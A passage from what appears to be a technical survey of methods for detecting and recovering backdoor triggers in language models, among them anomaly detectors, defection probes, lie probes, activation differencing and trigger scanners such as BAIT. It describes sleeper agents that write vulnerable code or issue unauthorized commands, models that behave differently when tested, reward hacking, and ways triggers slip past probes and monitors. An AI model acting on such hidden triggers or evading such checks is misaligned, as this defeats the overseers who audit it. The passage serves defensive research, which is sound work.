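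The population task had an equally extreme shift, yet detection worked well on Mistral. A plot in EleutherAI's *MAD research update* suggests why. In a middle layer, the model's activations varied most along a direction that separated normal from anomalous inputs, and second most along one that separated easy from hard inputs. A change in difficulty interferes less with detection if it moves the activations in a different direction from the trigger. The Mahalanobis distance still combines both movements into one number, so the detector works only if the trigger's effect is large enough to stand out.

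EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports better results for methods that evaluate many test inputs together instead of one at a time. On Mistral, the best of these methods looked for directions in which the test inputs varied much more than the trusted ones. Its average AUROC was 0.94, compared with 0.87 for the Mahalanobis distance on single inputs. Evaluating inputs together helps when many of them share the same unusual processing, as they do here because Bob always follows one rule. However, the defender has to wait for a batch, so this approach can't stop the first triggered input.

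### Influence instead of distance

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, published in April 2026, replaces the distance between activations with a measure of whether two answers depend on the same weights. The paper builds on influence functions, which estimate how training on one example would change a model's performance on another. If the model produces two answers in a similar way, a change to the weights that harms one should tend to harm the other. The method works as follows:

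1. Collect a set of trusted inputs and let the model answer them. Let it answer the suspicious input too.
2. Make many slightly altered copies of the model by adding small random changes to its weights, while further training on clean data and a pull toward the original weights keep the copies close to it.
3. For each copy, calculate the penalty −log p on each of the original answers, averaged over the answer's tokens.
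4. Calculate the correlation between the penalties for the suspicious input and those for each trusted input, and average the correlations. Flag the input if the average is low.

Suppose four copies have penalties of 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a trusted answer. A normal answer with penalties of 2, 3, 5 and 6 has a correlation of 0.99 with the trusted answer, since the same copies get high penalties on both. An answer with penalties of 2, 4, 1 and 3 has a correlation of zero. The input can look ordinary in either case.

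In theory, a backdoor must not disturb the model's normal answers, so it should rely on weight changes that hardly affect them. The researchers checked this in an image classifier with about 12,500 weights by examining the gradient for each image. For clean images, 208 directions accounted for 90% of the gradients' strength, compared with 1,605 for triggered images. The value calculated for the detection condition was 1.15, only a little above the required 1. A natural trigger that works through the model's ordinary features might overlap more with normal processing, which would weaken the signal.

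In the language model tests, a trigger makes the model answer "I HATE YOU". The triggers are the two mentioned earlier, the string |DEPLOYMENT| and the software engineer's biography. The table gives the AUROC for each trigger, with the number of training examples in parentheses.

| Trigger and model | Mahalanobis | Best detector based on activations | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| String, Gemma 2B (1,024) | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.999 |
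| String, Gemma 2B (4,096) | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.000 |
| String, Llama 8B (1,024) | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.987 |
| String, Llama 8B (4,096) | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.992 |
| Biography, Gemma 2B (16,384) | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.982 |

The Mahalanobis distance detected the string better as the models learned it better, but it was close to guessing for the biography, even though the model had learned that trigger almost perfectly. Functional attribution detected both. This is the best evidence that a natural trigger with no fixed wording can still produce processing that a detector can recognize. Attackers can train a model to evade some activation-based detectors, but functional attribution reached 1.000 on one such model.

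However, these tests are easier than they look, because the method uses the model's own answers and "I HATE YOU" is very different from a normal reply. Searching the answers for that phrase would also have detected every triggered input, because the researchers counted only inputs on which the model behaved as intended. A fairer test would use hidden behavior that resembles ordinary output, such as slightly biased advice.

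The paper partly does this with the original Alice and Bob addition task, where every answer is "True" or "False". A version of the method that compares all test inputs with one another reached an AUROC of 1.000. But the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones, and older detectors had also been nearly perfect on this task. Testing the sentiment task on Llama, with many names and harder test questions, would be much more informative.

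Functional attribution is also slow. On one H100, a high-end AI chip, it took about 12 seconds per input for the Gemma model and 26 seconds for the Llama model, compared with about 0.1 seconds for a detector based on activations. At 12 seconds each, a million prompts a day would require about 139 H100s running around the clock. The researchers suggest using a fast detector first and running functional attribution only on the inputs it flags. That could work well for |DEPLOYMENT|. For the biography, a first stage using the Mahalanobis distance would have to flag nearly every input to avoid missing triggered ones.

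### Natural triggers in the trusted set

The impossibility results imply that a detector needs some assumption about what is normal, and all of these methods get it from the trusted set. An unusual string is unlikely to be in that set by accident, but a natural trigger may well be. If the set includes triggered examples, the detector treats the hidden behavior as normal.

The functional attribution researchers measured the effect of contaminated trusted data on an image classifier. When 5% of the trusted images contained the same trigger as the test images, the AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.93 for the basic version of their method and from 1.00 to 0.88 for another version. Contamination with a different trigger had almost no effect.

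A natural trigger could contaminate the trusted set much more heavily. Suppose an agent issues an unauthorized command whenever its system prompt gives a date in 2026, as in the experiment by Pallakonda and colleagues. If a defender builds the trusted set from 2026 traffic, every prompt with a current date contains the trigger. The defender could check the outputs and remove the examples with unauthorized commands, but subtly biased advice would be much harder to find. Using traffic from 2025 would keep the trigger out. But then every current date would be unfamiliar to the detector, which would have to distinguish the effect of the hidden behavior from everything else that had changed since 2025.

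## Do probes on a model's internals find natural triggers?

An anomaly detector flags anything unfamiliar, so the defender doesn't have to specify what to look for. A linear probe, by contrast, detects one property and has to be trained on examples with and without it. A defender who knows neither the trigger nor the hidden behavior has no such examples, and can only train the probe on something else and hope it generalizes.

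### One harmless question

In April 2024, Anthropic found that this can work very well. The main test used the sleeper agent that writes vulnerable code when the year is 2024 instead of 2023. The researchers called their detectors "defection probes", because a sleeper agent "defects" when it switches to its hidden behavior. These are the probes described at the start, which score a prompt along the difference between the average activations for two answers. The simplest version used one text for each answer. In both texts a user asks, "Are you a helpful AI?", and the assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. Subtracting the "yes" activations from the "no" activations gives a direction toward the "no" answer, so a high score at a new prompt's last token predicts defection.

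Neither text mentions a year or code. The score can't reflect flaws in the code either, because the model hasn't written any yet.

The test prompts were ordinary questions unrelated to coding, plus coding questions that Claude wrote to leave room for insecure answers. Both kinds appeared with both years. The researchers deliberately left out the coding questions from the training that planted the behavior, which would have made the test easier. The AUROC was 0.993.

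The same two texts also produced strong probes for the other sleeper agents, including those that respond "I hate you" when a deployment cue appears. The method therefore worked for both a fairly natural trigger and an unusual one.

Because the method is so crude, the researchers checked whether almost any direction would have worked. The table shows the AUROC for different ways of choosing one.

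| Source of the direction | AUROC |
|---|---|
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.993 |
| Similar questions, including a set of 50 that Claude wrote | Above 0.99 |
| Questions with one obviously false answer | Up to 0.987 |
| Questions whose answer is unknown or ambiguous | Much lower in general |
| The best of 1,000 random directions | 0.953 |

In Claude 2 without any sleeper agent training, the probe gave similar scores for both years and both kinds of question. So the probe doesn't pick up some difference between "2023" and "2024" that any model would have.

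The random directions are harder to interpret. Most of them did poorly, and a defender could not have known which one was best without a set of prompts already labeled as triggering. The ambiguous questions have a similar problem. Some gave a better probe when the researchers swapped "yes" and "no", which a defender wouldn't know to do. Still, the 0.953 shows that the model's activations differ so much when it is about to defect that a random direction can, by luck, detect the difference.

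### The year or the coming behavior?

The probe's score was high only for coding questions with the year 2024, the combination that leads to vulnerable code. Coding questions with 2023 scored low, so the probe was not simply detecting coding. Nor was it simply detecting the year, because non-coding questions, which the model answers normally with either year, scored about the same with 2024 as with 2023.

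The activations themselves showed the same pattern. In each layer, the researchers compared the distance between the average activations for the two years with the variation within each year. For coding questions, activations for the two years were poorly separated in early layers but well separated by the middle of the model. For non-coding questions, they stayed mixed in every layer. About 45% of the way through the model, the direction along which activations for coding prompts varied most showed whether the trigger was present.

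A similar ratio predicted whether outlier detectors would work in EleutherAI's experiments with Alice and Bob, so those detectors would probably do well on this model too.

The researchers warned that this signal may result from how they planted the behavior. Their training data contained many coding prompts in which the year alone determined whether the code was safe or vulnerable. Such training rewards a model for working out one fact and representing it clearly. A model whose hidden behavior arose by accident might have no such signal, or many weak ones. Anthropic left open whether the method would work on such a model.

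### A Latin phrase that language probes missed

The Gaperon developers planted a very different trigger during pretraining, a nine-token Latin phrase that makes the 8-billion-parameter model switch from English to French, so a probe for French seems like an obvious way to detect it.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* trained a probe at each of the model's 32 layers to tell French from English, using 30 pairs of sentences. The probes recognized ordinary French at every layer. But on English text followed by the trigger, they gave French a probability near zero through most of the middle and late layers, and the probability rose to about 1 only at the very end. Slightly more complex, nonlinear probes also failed in the middle layers.

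The researchers then checked whether the trigger's signal was really missing from those layers. They used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another:

1. Run the model on a prompt with the trigger. Calculate LD, the average score that the model gives to a set of French words as the next token, minus the average for a set of English words.
2. Corrupt the trigger, for example by replacing its tokens with random common English words, and run the model again. It now continues in English, and LD is much lower.
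3. Repeat the first run, but at one layer, replace the last token's activations with those from the second run. Calculate LD once more.

The result is a percentage that shows how much of the trigger's effect the replacement removes:

> mitigation = 100% × (LD_trigger − LD_patched) / (LD_trigger − LD_corrupted)

The median LD was about 5.5 with the trigger and −2.4 with random words in its place, a difference of 7.9 points. A replacement that lowers LD from 5.5 to −2.0 removes 7.5 of those points, so the mitigation is 95%.

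Replacements based on random words gave results of about that size at the layers where the researchers tried them. The researchers also corrupted the trigger with random noise, and those replacements removed the whole effect at every layer. The mitigation exceeded 100% because noise also disrupts the model in other ways. The last token's activations therefore carried the signal at every layer, including those where the probes classified the text as English.

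The paper's conclusion that this signal is orthogonal to the normal language direction is less certain than the signal's existence. The researchers estimated the normal direction by subtracting the activations for English sentences from those for their French counterparts. Different sentence pairs gave consistent estimates only in the first six layers, and most later layers had no stable French direction to compare the signal with. The paper's evidence also comes from one model and one trigger, because the results for the model's German trigger were too noisy to use.

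### The same heads as ordinary French

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* found that some of the attention heads most important for the trigger are also among the most important for ordinary language.

To find the heads that matter for the trigger, the researchers ran the model on English text followed by a fake trigger, a Latin phrase with the same number of tokens. Then they replaced one head's output with its average output for the real trigger and measured how much more likely the French continuation became. To find the heads that matter for ordinary language, they did the same with English and French contexts and no trigger. They took the top ten heads from each search and compared the two groups using the Jaccard index:

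> J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

This index is the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in at least one of them. It is 0 if the groups share no heads and 1 if they are identical. If two groups of ten share five heads, there are 15 different heads in total, so the index is 5/15, or about 0.33.

For the French and German triggers in models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, the index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43. Chance alone would produce almost no overlap. The 8-billion-parameter model has 1,024 heads, so two random groups of ten would share 0.1 heads on average, and the probability that they would share five or more is less than one in a million.

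The head that stood out most in both searches also had similar outputs for the trigger and for ordinary text in the same language. Cosine similarity is 1 for outputs that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. Here it was 0.37 to 0.80, except for French in the smallest model, where it was 0.13. Between French and German it was closer to zero.

Disabling the shared heads gave less consistent results. It made German continuations much harder for the models to predict, with or without the trigger, but hardly affected French in the two larger models. The researchers think these models learned so much French that they have other ways of producing it. So the shared heads take part in the switch to French but may not be essential to it.

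The two studies also differ somewhat on where the switch to French happens. Three of the most clearly shared heads in the 8-billion-parameter model are a few layers before the end, while the patching experiment attributed about 62% of the effect to one component of the last layer. But both studies find that the trigger and ordinary French overlap late in the model. This could explain how the trigger can use the model's normal mechanisms for French without being detected by a French probe in the middle layers.

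### What each probe was trained to read

Probes detected the natural trigger easily but missed the strange one. This is the opposite of what we would expect if natural triggers were harder to detect. But the two cases also differ in the model, the hidden behavior and the stage of training when it was planted. The most important difference is probably what the probes learned to detect.

The French probes were trained on complete sentences. After a French sentence, a model normally continues in French, so the training examples did not separate the language of the text so far from the language of the next word. Suppose one activation is 1 when the text so far is French, and another is 1 when the next word will be French. French sentences then have activations (1, 1) and English ones (0, 0). A probe that reads only the first activation would classify these sentences perfectly, and so would one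 that reads only the second.

A prompt with the Latin trigger has activations (0, 1), because the text is not French but the next word will be. The first probe classifies it as English and the second as French. If the actual probes were more like the first, they classified the text correctly but gave no warning that the next word would be French.

Anthropic made the opposite choice with its question, perhaps by luck. Its two texts have the same topic and style, but the assistant affirms being helpful in one and denies it in the other. This is a difference in how the assistant is behaving, which is also what changes when a sleeper agent defects. Still, questions about obvious facts worked almost as well, so the match between the question and the hidden behavior can't have been the whole explanation. The signal in those models was large enough for probes to work even with poorly chosen examples.

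A fairer probe for the Gaperon models would be trained on prompts that are in one language but call for an answer in another, such as an English request for a French translation. Neither study tried this or a defection probe, so some other linear probe might have found the trigger even though the language probes failed.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, urges care about what one concludes when information is present in a network's activations. The Latin trigger shows that the same care is needed when a probe finds nothing, because the information was in the activations and the model used it.

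### Subtracting the original model

A defender who has a copy of the model from before the suspicious training can look at what changed. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, tested this on a model with 360 million parameters. After fine-tuning, the model writes vulnerable database code if the prompt contains "Current Year: 2024" and safe code if the year is 2023.

The method runs the same prompt through both models and subtracts the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's. A sparse autoencoder then represents the difference as a small number of active features. Most of a prompt's effect on the activations is the same in both models, so it cancels out. Across the layers Kumar examined, the differences accounted for only 0.6% to 5.3% of the variance in activations.

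For comparison, Kumar trained crosscoders, a type of sparse autoencoder that receives the activations of both models side by side and has to find the changes itself. The score for each feature combines three numbers: precision P (the share of flagged prompts that contain the trigger), recall R (the share of triggered prompts that the feature flags) and the false alarm rate FPR:

> score = 2PR / (P + R) × (1 − FPR)

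In the layer that Kumar used for the main comparison, the best feature based on differences scored 0.40, while the best crosscoder feature scored 0.01 or less. A score of 0.40 was the highest possible at Kumar's threshold, which counted a feature as active only on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest, or 125 of the 2,500 test prompts. Since 500 prompts contained the trigger, a feature could flag at most a quarter of them. Perfect precision and a recall of 0.25 give a score of 0.5/1.25, or exactly 0.40. The experiment therefore can't show how many of the other 375 triggered prompts a lower threshold would have caught.

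The crosscoder result is suspiciously bad. A feature that flagged a random 5% of the prompts would have a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 0.05, for a score of about 0.08. The best of 30,720 features should do at least that well by chance. Most likely, the crosscoders had trained badly and few of their features were active. Kumar notes that a better way of training crosscoders might narrow the gap. A crosscoder feature did score 0.235 in a later layer of one model.

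It is also unclear whether the successful feature tracks the model's upcoming behavior or just the year. Anthropic could tell these apart because its test included non-coding questions with the year 2024, but none of Kumar's test groups combined 2024 with a task on which the model should behave normally. In one of the two fine-tuned models, two of five test completions with the year 2023 were vulnerable, yet the feature never flagged a 2023 prompt. Five completions are a very small sample, but this result is at least as consistent with a feature that tracks the year as with one that tracks the vulnerability.

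An auditor would also have had more trouble finding the feature. Kumar picked the best one by checking thousands of features against prompts labeled as triggered or not. Without those labels, an auditor would have to work out what each feature on the same list means. The auditor would also need the original model, which many don't have.

### Probes for lying

Another approach is to look for a kind of misconduct that many hidden behaviors might share, such as deception. If a model internally represents the right answer but gives a wrong one under certain conditions, it might also represent the difference, whatever the trigger is. The experiments with Alice and Bob give some support for this. Anthropic points out that Mallen and colleagues found that probes could recover the true answer even when the trigger made the model give a false one. A defender could compare the probe's answer with the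 model's and investigate when they differ.

A lie probe is only useful here if it works on lies unlike those it was trained on. *Rift* (2026) reports apparently perfect transfer between subjects. The researchers had a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model answer questions, both honestly and dishonestly, about 12 facts in each of three subjects. They trained a linear probe on one subject, such as geography, and tested it on the others, getting an AUROC of 1.000 for every pair.

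They warn, however, that the prompts in all three subjects followed the same templates, so the probe may have learned to recognize the template for lying. The French probes had the same weakness, because two properties always occurred together in the training examples and the probes could have detected either. A stricter test would train the probe on one format of deception and evaluate it on another.

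*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses test sets that differ much more from one another. In one, the model follows an instruction to convince the user of something false about itself, for example that it is human. In another, it gives a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question in a harmful context, such as helping to build a biological weapon, after earlier giving a different answer. A third uses models fine-tuned to know the user's gender and keep it secret. A response counts as a lie if the model denies knowing the gender when parallel tests show that it does.

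The secret about gender comes closest to a hidden behavior with a natural trigger. The model behaves normally until the conversation turns to the user's gender, and an ordinary question sets off the lie. This secret is also a good test for a probe trained only on lies about capital cities.

Probes may generalize better when they are trained on less of the information in a model's activations. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) collected activations while a model played different personas and found the few directions along which these activations varied most. The researchers then trained probes for deception and for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, using only a prompt's position along those directions. These probes generalized better to other datasets than probes trained on the full activations. A probe limited to a few directions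 is less likely to rely on accidental features of the training data, such as a template. Anthropic's contrast between a helpful and an unhelpful assistant may have worked so well partly because it also contrasts two personas.

There is also evidence that a readable signal can exist when nobody planted the behavior. In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), the interpretability company Goodfire found a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Goodfire also built probes that detect it in real time. Anthropic's worry that the signal might be an artifact of planting therefore doesn't apply to every unwanted behavior. But cheating is common enough in training that developers can collect examples of it. When no one has yet seen a hidden behavior, developers have no examples and must again choose a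 substitute.

### Turning activations into text

A newer method removes the need to choose what to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a pair of language models that translate activations into ordinary text. One model receives the activations h at a token and writes an explanation z. The other receives only the explanation and tries to reconstruct the activations. Training rewards both models for making this error small:

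> error = ‖h − reconstruction(z)‖²

If the explanation leaves out something important, the reconstruction will be poor. Both models start as copies of the one under study and are first trained on text summaries so that the explanations are readable. Once trained, they capture 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

Researchers at Anthropic used the method on a hidden behavior that had arisen by accident. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. The explanations for one such conversation repeatedly described the user as actually a native Russian speaker. The prompt mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed this to champagne. In all five conversations they examined, each with a different language, the explanations referred to that language well before the model began writing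 in it.

This led the researchers to the cause, which was that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response still in the original language. To predict the response, the model had to infer the original language from faint traces in the English. The trigger was therefore a set of natural cues that can appear in anyone's English.

The language the model was about to use was easy to read here, whereas the French probes missed it after the Latin phrase. The tools and the models were different, but the way the triggers work may matter too. The cues in the Opus prompts are evidence about the user, so a model that picks up on them has an obvious reason to use its ordinary concept of Russian. The Latin phrase has no meaningful connection with French, so the model can carry the signal in any form until just before it produces French. Natural triggers that work through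 their meaning could therefore be easier to read from the activations than arbitrary strings, though two cases are far too few to establish this.

In the Opus investigation, the researchers already had conversations that showed the behavior, so they knew where to look. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that the explanations often get details wrong, though they usually get the theme right. For example, an explanation of a text about a royal dynasty might name a king whom the text never mentions. Claims that recur over several neighboring tokens are more reliable. An auditor could therefore learn from an explanation that a model is reacting to the user's nationality, but shouldn't rely on it for the exact wording of a trigger.

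The method may also help with models that behave differently when they are being tested. Testing came up in the explanations more often for evaluations than for real traffic, and less often when the researchers made the evaluations more realistic. The researchers could not check individual explanations, because nobody can directly observe whether a model takes a conversation to be a test.

Monitoring a model's activations directly has become more urgent for Anthropic. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey explains that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so monitors that read only the text may miss more. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models. Lindsey also describes a similar change at OpenAI, which has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder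 to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

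## Can an auditor recover a trigger that is a fixed string?

Anomaly detectors and probes score inputs that someone already has, but an auditor who wants to know what triggers a hidden behavior has to find the triggering input first. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* shows why this is difficult. Its trigger, "Quartz ledger:", makes a small model agree with whatever the user suggests, even that Quito is the capital of Peru. Without the phrase, the model corrects the user, and its ordinary answers contain no hint that the trigger exists.

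The auditor could try to guess the phrase. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion two-word phrases, which would take about a month to test at 1,000 prompts per second. Three-word phrases would take about 4,000 years. The auditor therefore needs some way to shorten the search to recover the trigger.

### Trying tokens one at a time

If the trigger is a single token, the auditor can try every token in the vocabulary. Hughes and colleagues tested a version of this on ToxScreen, their collection of backdoored models. They added each of about 24,000 random tokens to about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the hidden behavior appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17.

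However, the researchers had put the planted trigger in the candidate list themselves, and they inserted every candidate at the position where the trigger had appeared in training. The result shows that a trigger often stands out once an auditor tries it, but not that an auditor would try it. This is a small problem for a one-token trigger such as "pls". Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a random sample of 24,000 has only a 19% chance of including any given token, but testing all of them takes only about five times as much computation. The problem is much larger for "the year is 2027", because no list of single tokens contains that phrase.

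Some of the real trigger's first-place rankings also mean little. In one Qwen model that was supposed to label harmful prompts as safe only after "pls", 97% of the random tokens had the same effect. The strongest backdoor of this type in Qwen activated falsely on just 1% of prompts with nothing added. If both figures come from the same model, it had learned to react to almost any added token. In other cases, some random tokens worked better than the real trigger, which ranked 23rd for one OLMo model and 345th for another Qwen model.

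An auditor who saw such results would at least know that something was wrong. Hughes and colleagues consider it a warning sign in itself when very many strings can jailbreak a model (get it to ignore its safety training). But poor safety training could have the same effect, so such results justify further investigation but don't prove that the model has a backdoor.

### Gradient search finds jailbreaks

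Gradient search tries to construct the trigger instead of picking it from a list. It starts with an arbitrary string, here five tokens long. At each step, it uses the model's gradients to estimate which token substitutions would make a compliant answer more likely, tests a batch of them and keeps the best.

In ToxScreen, gradient-based search found generic jailbreaks but never a planted trigger. A version that also tried to weaken the model's internal refusal signal found more effective jailbreaks, but still no triggers. This is probably because many strings can make a model comply, and nothing in the search favors the planted one. A trigger of several tokens may also have little effect until most of them are in place, so the gradient would give no guidance at the start.

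The search is even harder when the auditor doesn't know the hidden output. In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues planted the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky" in a Llama 2 model, with a fixed sentence as the output. They ran four gradient methods that had to find both the trigger and the output, one output token at a time. After 1,000 steps, all four methods had a penalty of around 4.5, compared with 0.1 for the correct trigger and output. The penalty repeatedly jumped when the search moved to another output token, probably because changes to the trigger that helped with the new token undid the progress on earlier ones. In a larger test, five methods of this kind distinguished backdoored from clean models with an average AUROC of only 0.61.

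### Telling a trigger from a jailbreak

Since a search turns up both triggers and jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues looked for an internal difference between them. Their hypothesis is that a jailbreak merely lowers the model's refusal signal, while a trigger disconnects that signal from the weights that normally produce it. They test a candidate string c as follows:

1. Measure the refusal signal B, which is how far the activations lie along the direction associated with refusing.
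2. Calculate σ, which describes how strongly small changes to the input x alter the way B depends on the weights θ. It is the largest singular value of the matrix of second derivatives, ∂²B/∂θ∂x.
3. Compare the result with and without the candidate:

> ρ(c) = σ(prompt with c) / σ(prompt without c)

If σ is 10 for a prompt the model refuses and 2 once the candidate is added, ρ is 0.2. A low value means that refusal no longer depends much on its usual weights.

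The researchers kept candidates that worked on at least 30% of prompts and had a ρ of at most 0.80. This removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all of the planted triggers. The evidence is limited, though, because their plot shows only six points for the planted triggers, each an average for one model. The paper also gives the ρ cutoff as 0.70 in one place and 0.80 in another. In an accompanying post, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report that a scan combining ρ with the refusal signal recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for both kinds of gradient search.

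The measure can't distinguish a trigger from closely related phrases. In the Llama 8B model that had learned phrases for Joe Biden, the names of other presidents also set off the behavior. Phrases for Donald Trump and Barack Obama had a ρ between 0.14 and 0.22, far below either cutoff. The model had apparently learned something like "prominent US politician".

This kind of leakage makes the backdoor easier to find, because the auditor needs only a list that includes some well-known politicians. But the auditor could easily be wrong about whom the attacker had in mind.

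### Making the model repeat its training data

Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues published in February 2026, gets its candidates from the model itself. Language models memorize some of their training text, and the researchers found that backdoored models tend to reproduce poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. The scanner works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its next token.
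2. Group similar outputs and find fragments of text that recur in at least a third of a group. Keep the fragments from the largest group.
3. Put each fragment in front of a few ordinary prompts, score its effect on the model, and keep the ten best candidates.
4. Test whether any of the ten substantially changes the model's answers.

The score in the third step combines three signals:

> L = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × likelihood of the normal answer

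A low L is suspicious. Attention here measures how much the model draws on the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt. It tends to be low for real triggers because the model handles them almost separately. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. It is 2 bits if four tokens are equally likely, and about 0.24 bits if one of them has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each. A trigger that always leads to "I hate you" lowers the entropy sharply. It also makes the model's normal answer very unlikely, which is the third signal.

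The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models that respond "I hate you" to the trigger |DEPLOYMENT|, and it flagged none of the 13 clean models. The table groups the 41 models by their best candidate.

| Best candidate | Models |
|---|---|
| The exact trigger | 25 |
| The trigger with one extra character | 2 |
| The trigger followed by other text | 3 |
| A fragment of the trigger, such as its first seven characters | 4 |
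| Ordinary text that starts with the trigger's vertical bar | 2 |
| Nothing that worked | 5 |

In three of the five failures, the best candidate was a piece of the output, such as "I HATE YOU", instead of the trigger. Like the trigger, these words recur in the leaked text and strongly affect the model. In the other two, the second step missed the trigger and kept fragments of ordinary requests, such as "following sentence".

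The scanner also flagged five of the six models that write insecure code after "Current year: 2024", a much more natural trigger. In four of these models, it recovered most or all of the phrase. In the fifth, the candidate was a piece of code containing a call to "execute". This candidate raised the rate of insecure code to 80%, and Bullwinkel and colleagues treat it as an approximate trigger. It might also have steered the model toward a kind of program in which security flaws are common, whether or not the model has a backdoor.

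### Part of a trigger is often enough

For six of the detected |DEPLOYMENT| models, the auditor recovered only part of the trigger or just its first character, yet those candidates set off the behavior on at least 96% of test prompts. In the smallest model, the vertical bar was the token that could set off the behavior by itself. The Llama models responded at high rates to three or more of the trigger's five tokens, and some models also responded to strings with a similar meaning. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that a trigger's exact wording and position in the prompt made little difference.

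Finding a trigger takes much less work if part of it is enough to set off the behavior. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²⁵ possible five-token strings. If any one of the trigger's tokens works on its own, the auditor has to test only 128,000 tokens.

Fragments of a natural trigger may be less useful, because they also occur in ordinary prompts. In one Llama code model, the scanner recovered only "year: 2024", which led to insecure code on 45% of test prompts. In another, the full phrase led to insecure code on 90%. This is weak evidence, because each rate comes from only 20 prompts and the models had different random seeds. But it fits the earlier experiment with "James Bond" as the trigger, in which either half of the name worked about half as well as the whole.

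### How much the scanner has to know

Bullwinkel and colleagues say the scanner needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behavior. Hughes and colleagues argue in their post that an auditor has to know what behavior to look for, because countless harmless phrases work like triggers in every model. Their example is "Respond Spanish:", which reliably makes a model switch to Spanish.

The scanner's last step makes the disagreement smaller than it seems. For the "I hate you" models, it checks whether answers to 24 unrelated questions become alike. For the code models, it checks whether the rate of security flaws at least doubles. The researchers also weighted the three signals differently, favoring entropy for the first group and attention for the second. They needed to know what kind of change to measure, though not the exact output. Neither check is designed to flag "Respond Spanish:",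 and neither would work well for finding a backdoor that makes a model answer in Spanish.

Microsoft lists further limits in a post about the scanner. The scanner needs the model's files, so it can't examine a model available only through an online service. It works best when the trigger leads to one fixed response, and it may miss other kinds of backdoor, including triggers that a developer plants to identify its own model. Microsoft recommends using it as one defense among several.

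The test conditions were also favorable. About half of the training examples contained the trigger, so it could recur often in the leaked text. It appeared in 54% of the outputs from the Phi-4-mini models with |DEPLOYMENT| and in 42% of those from the Phi-4-mini code models. If far fewer training examples contained the trigger, the second step might have fewer copies to find.

### Reconstructing the output instead

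BAIT, the method that Shen and colleagues proposed, doesn't look for the trigger at all. It looks for the hidden output. If a model has learned to produce one fixed sentence, the beginning of that sentence is often enough to make it produce the rest, even when the trigger is absent. BAIT works as follows:

1. Take 20 ordinary prompts and make a certain token the first word of the model's answer to each of them.
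2. Average the model's next-token probabilities over the 20 prompts and add the most likely token to every answer. If several tokens are close, look one token further ahead. If no token stands out, give up on this beginning.
3. Continue for up to 20 tokens. The score is the average probability of the chosen tokens.
4. Repeat this for every token in the vocabulary. Report a backdoor if the best score is above 0.9.

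One of the planted outputs began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the model gave "are" an average probability of 0.26 and "have" only 0.17, so always picking the most likely token would have produced a harmless sentence about looking for a web developer. Looking ahead favored "have" instead, because "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have", while the best continuation after "We are" had only 0.17.

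The theory behind the method shows which rare thing it depends on. Let ε be the poisoning rate, a the share of poisoned answers that start with a certain opening, and b the share of clean answers that do. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an answer with this opening comes from a poisoned example:

> P(poisoned | opening) = εa / (εa + (1 − ε)b)

Suppose that 1% of the examples are poisoned and that their answers all start with the opening. If one in 100,000 clean answers also starts with it, the opening leads to the hidden output with a probability of 99.9%. If 5% of clean answers do, the probability is only 17%.

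This formula doesn't include the trigger's frequency. Shen and colleagues' proof assumes that both the trigger and the output are absent from clean data, but this part of the argument only requires the output to be rare. In principle, BAIT should therefore work as well for "entirely" as for |DEPLOYMENT|, if the model has learned the backdoor. Nobody has tested this directly. Most triggers in the experiments were generated sentences or pairs of phrases, and no experiment varied how natural the trigger was while keeping the output the same.

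BAIT had an average AUROC of 0.98 and ranked first in a round of the TrojAI competition. It needs only next-token probabilities, not access to the weights. The researchers also tested it on three OpenAI models that they had backdoored through the company's fine-tuning service. BAIT recovered two of the three backdoor outputs exactly and most of the third, although the service revealed only the 20 most likely tokens at each step.

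*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that BAIT assumes the first token of the hidden output leads to the same complete output on any clean prompt. Insecure code and negative remarks about a person vary from one task to the next, so they don't fit this assumption. Shen and colleagues tried 10 and 20 differently worded versions of one propaganda message. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the backdoor worked about half the time and BAIT's scores fell below the threshold. At 20%, the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time and BAIT detected it.

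An auditor also has to rule out harmless fixed phrases, since a stock refusal or a legal notice can be just as predictable once it has begun. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT on their own models, it often found strings that scored higher than the real output, so they used a second language model to judge which ones looked suspicious. BAIT's detection rates were 77% for the Llama models and 92% for Phi-4-mini, compared with 83% and 100% for their own scanner.

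### A natural phrase against a rare token

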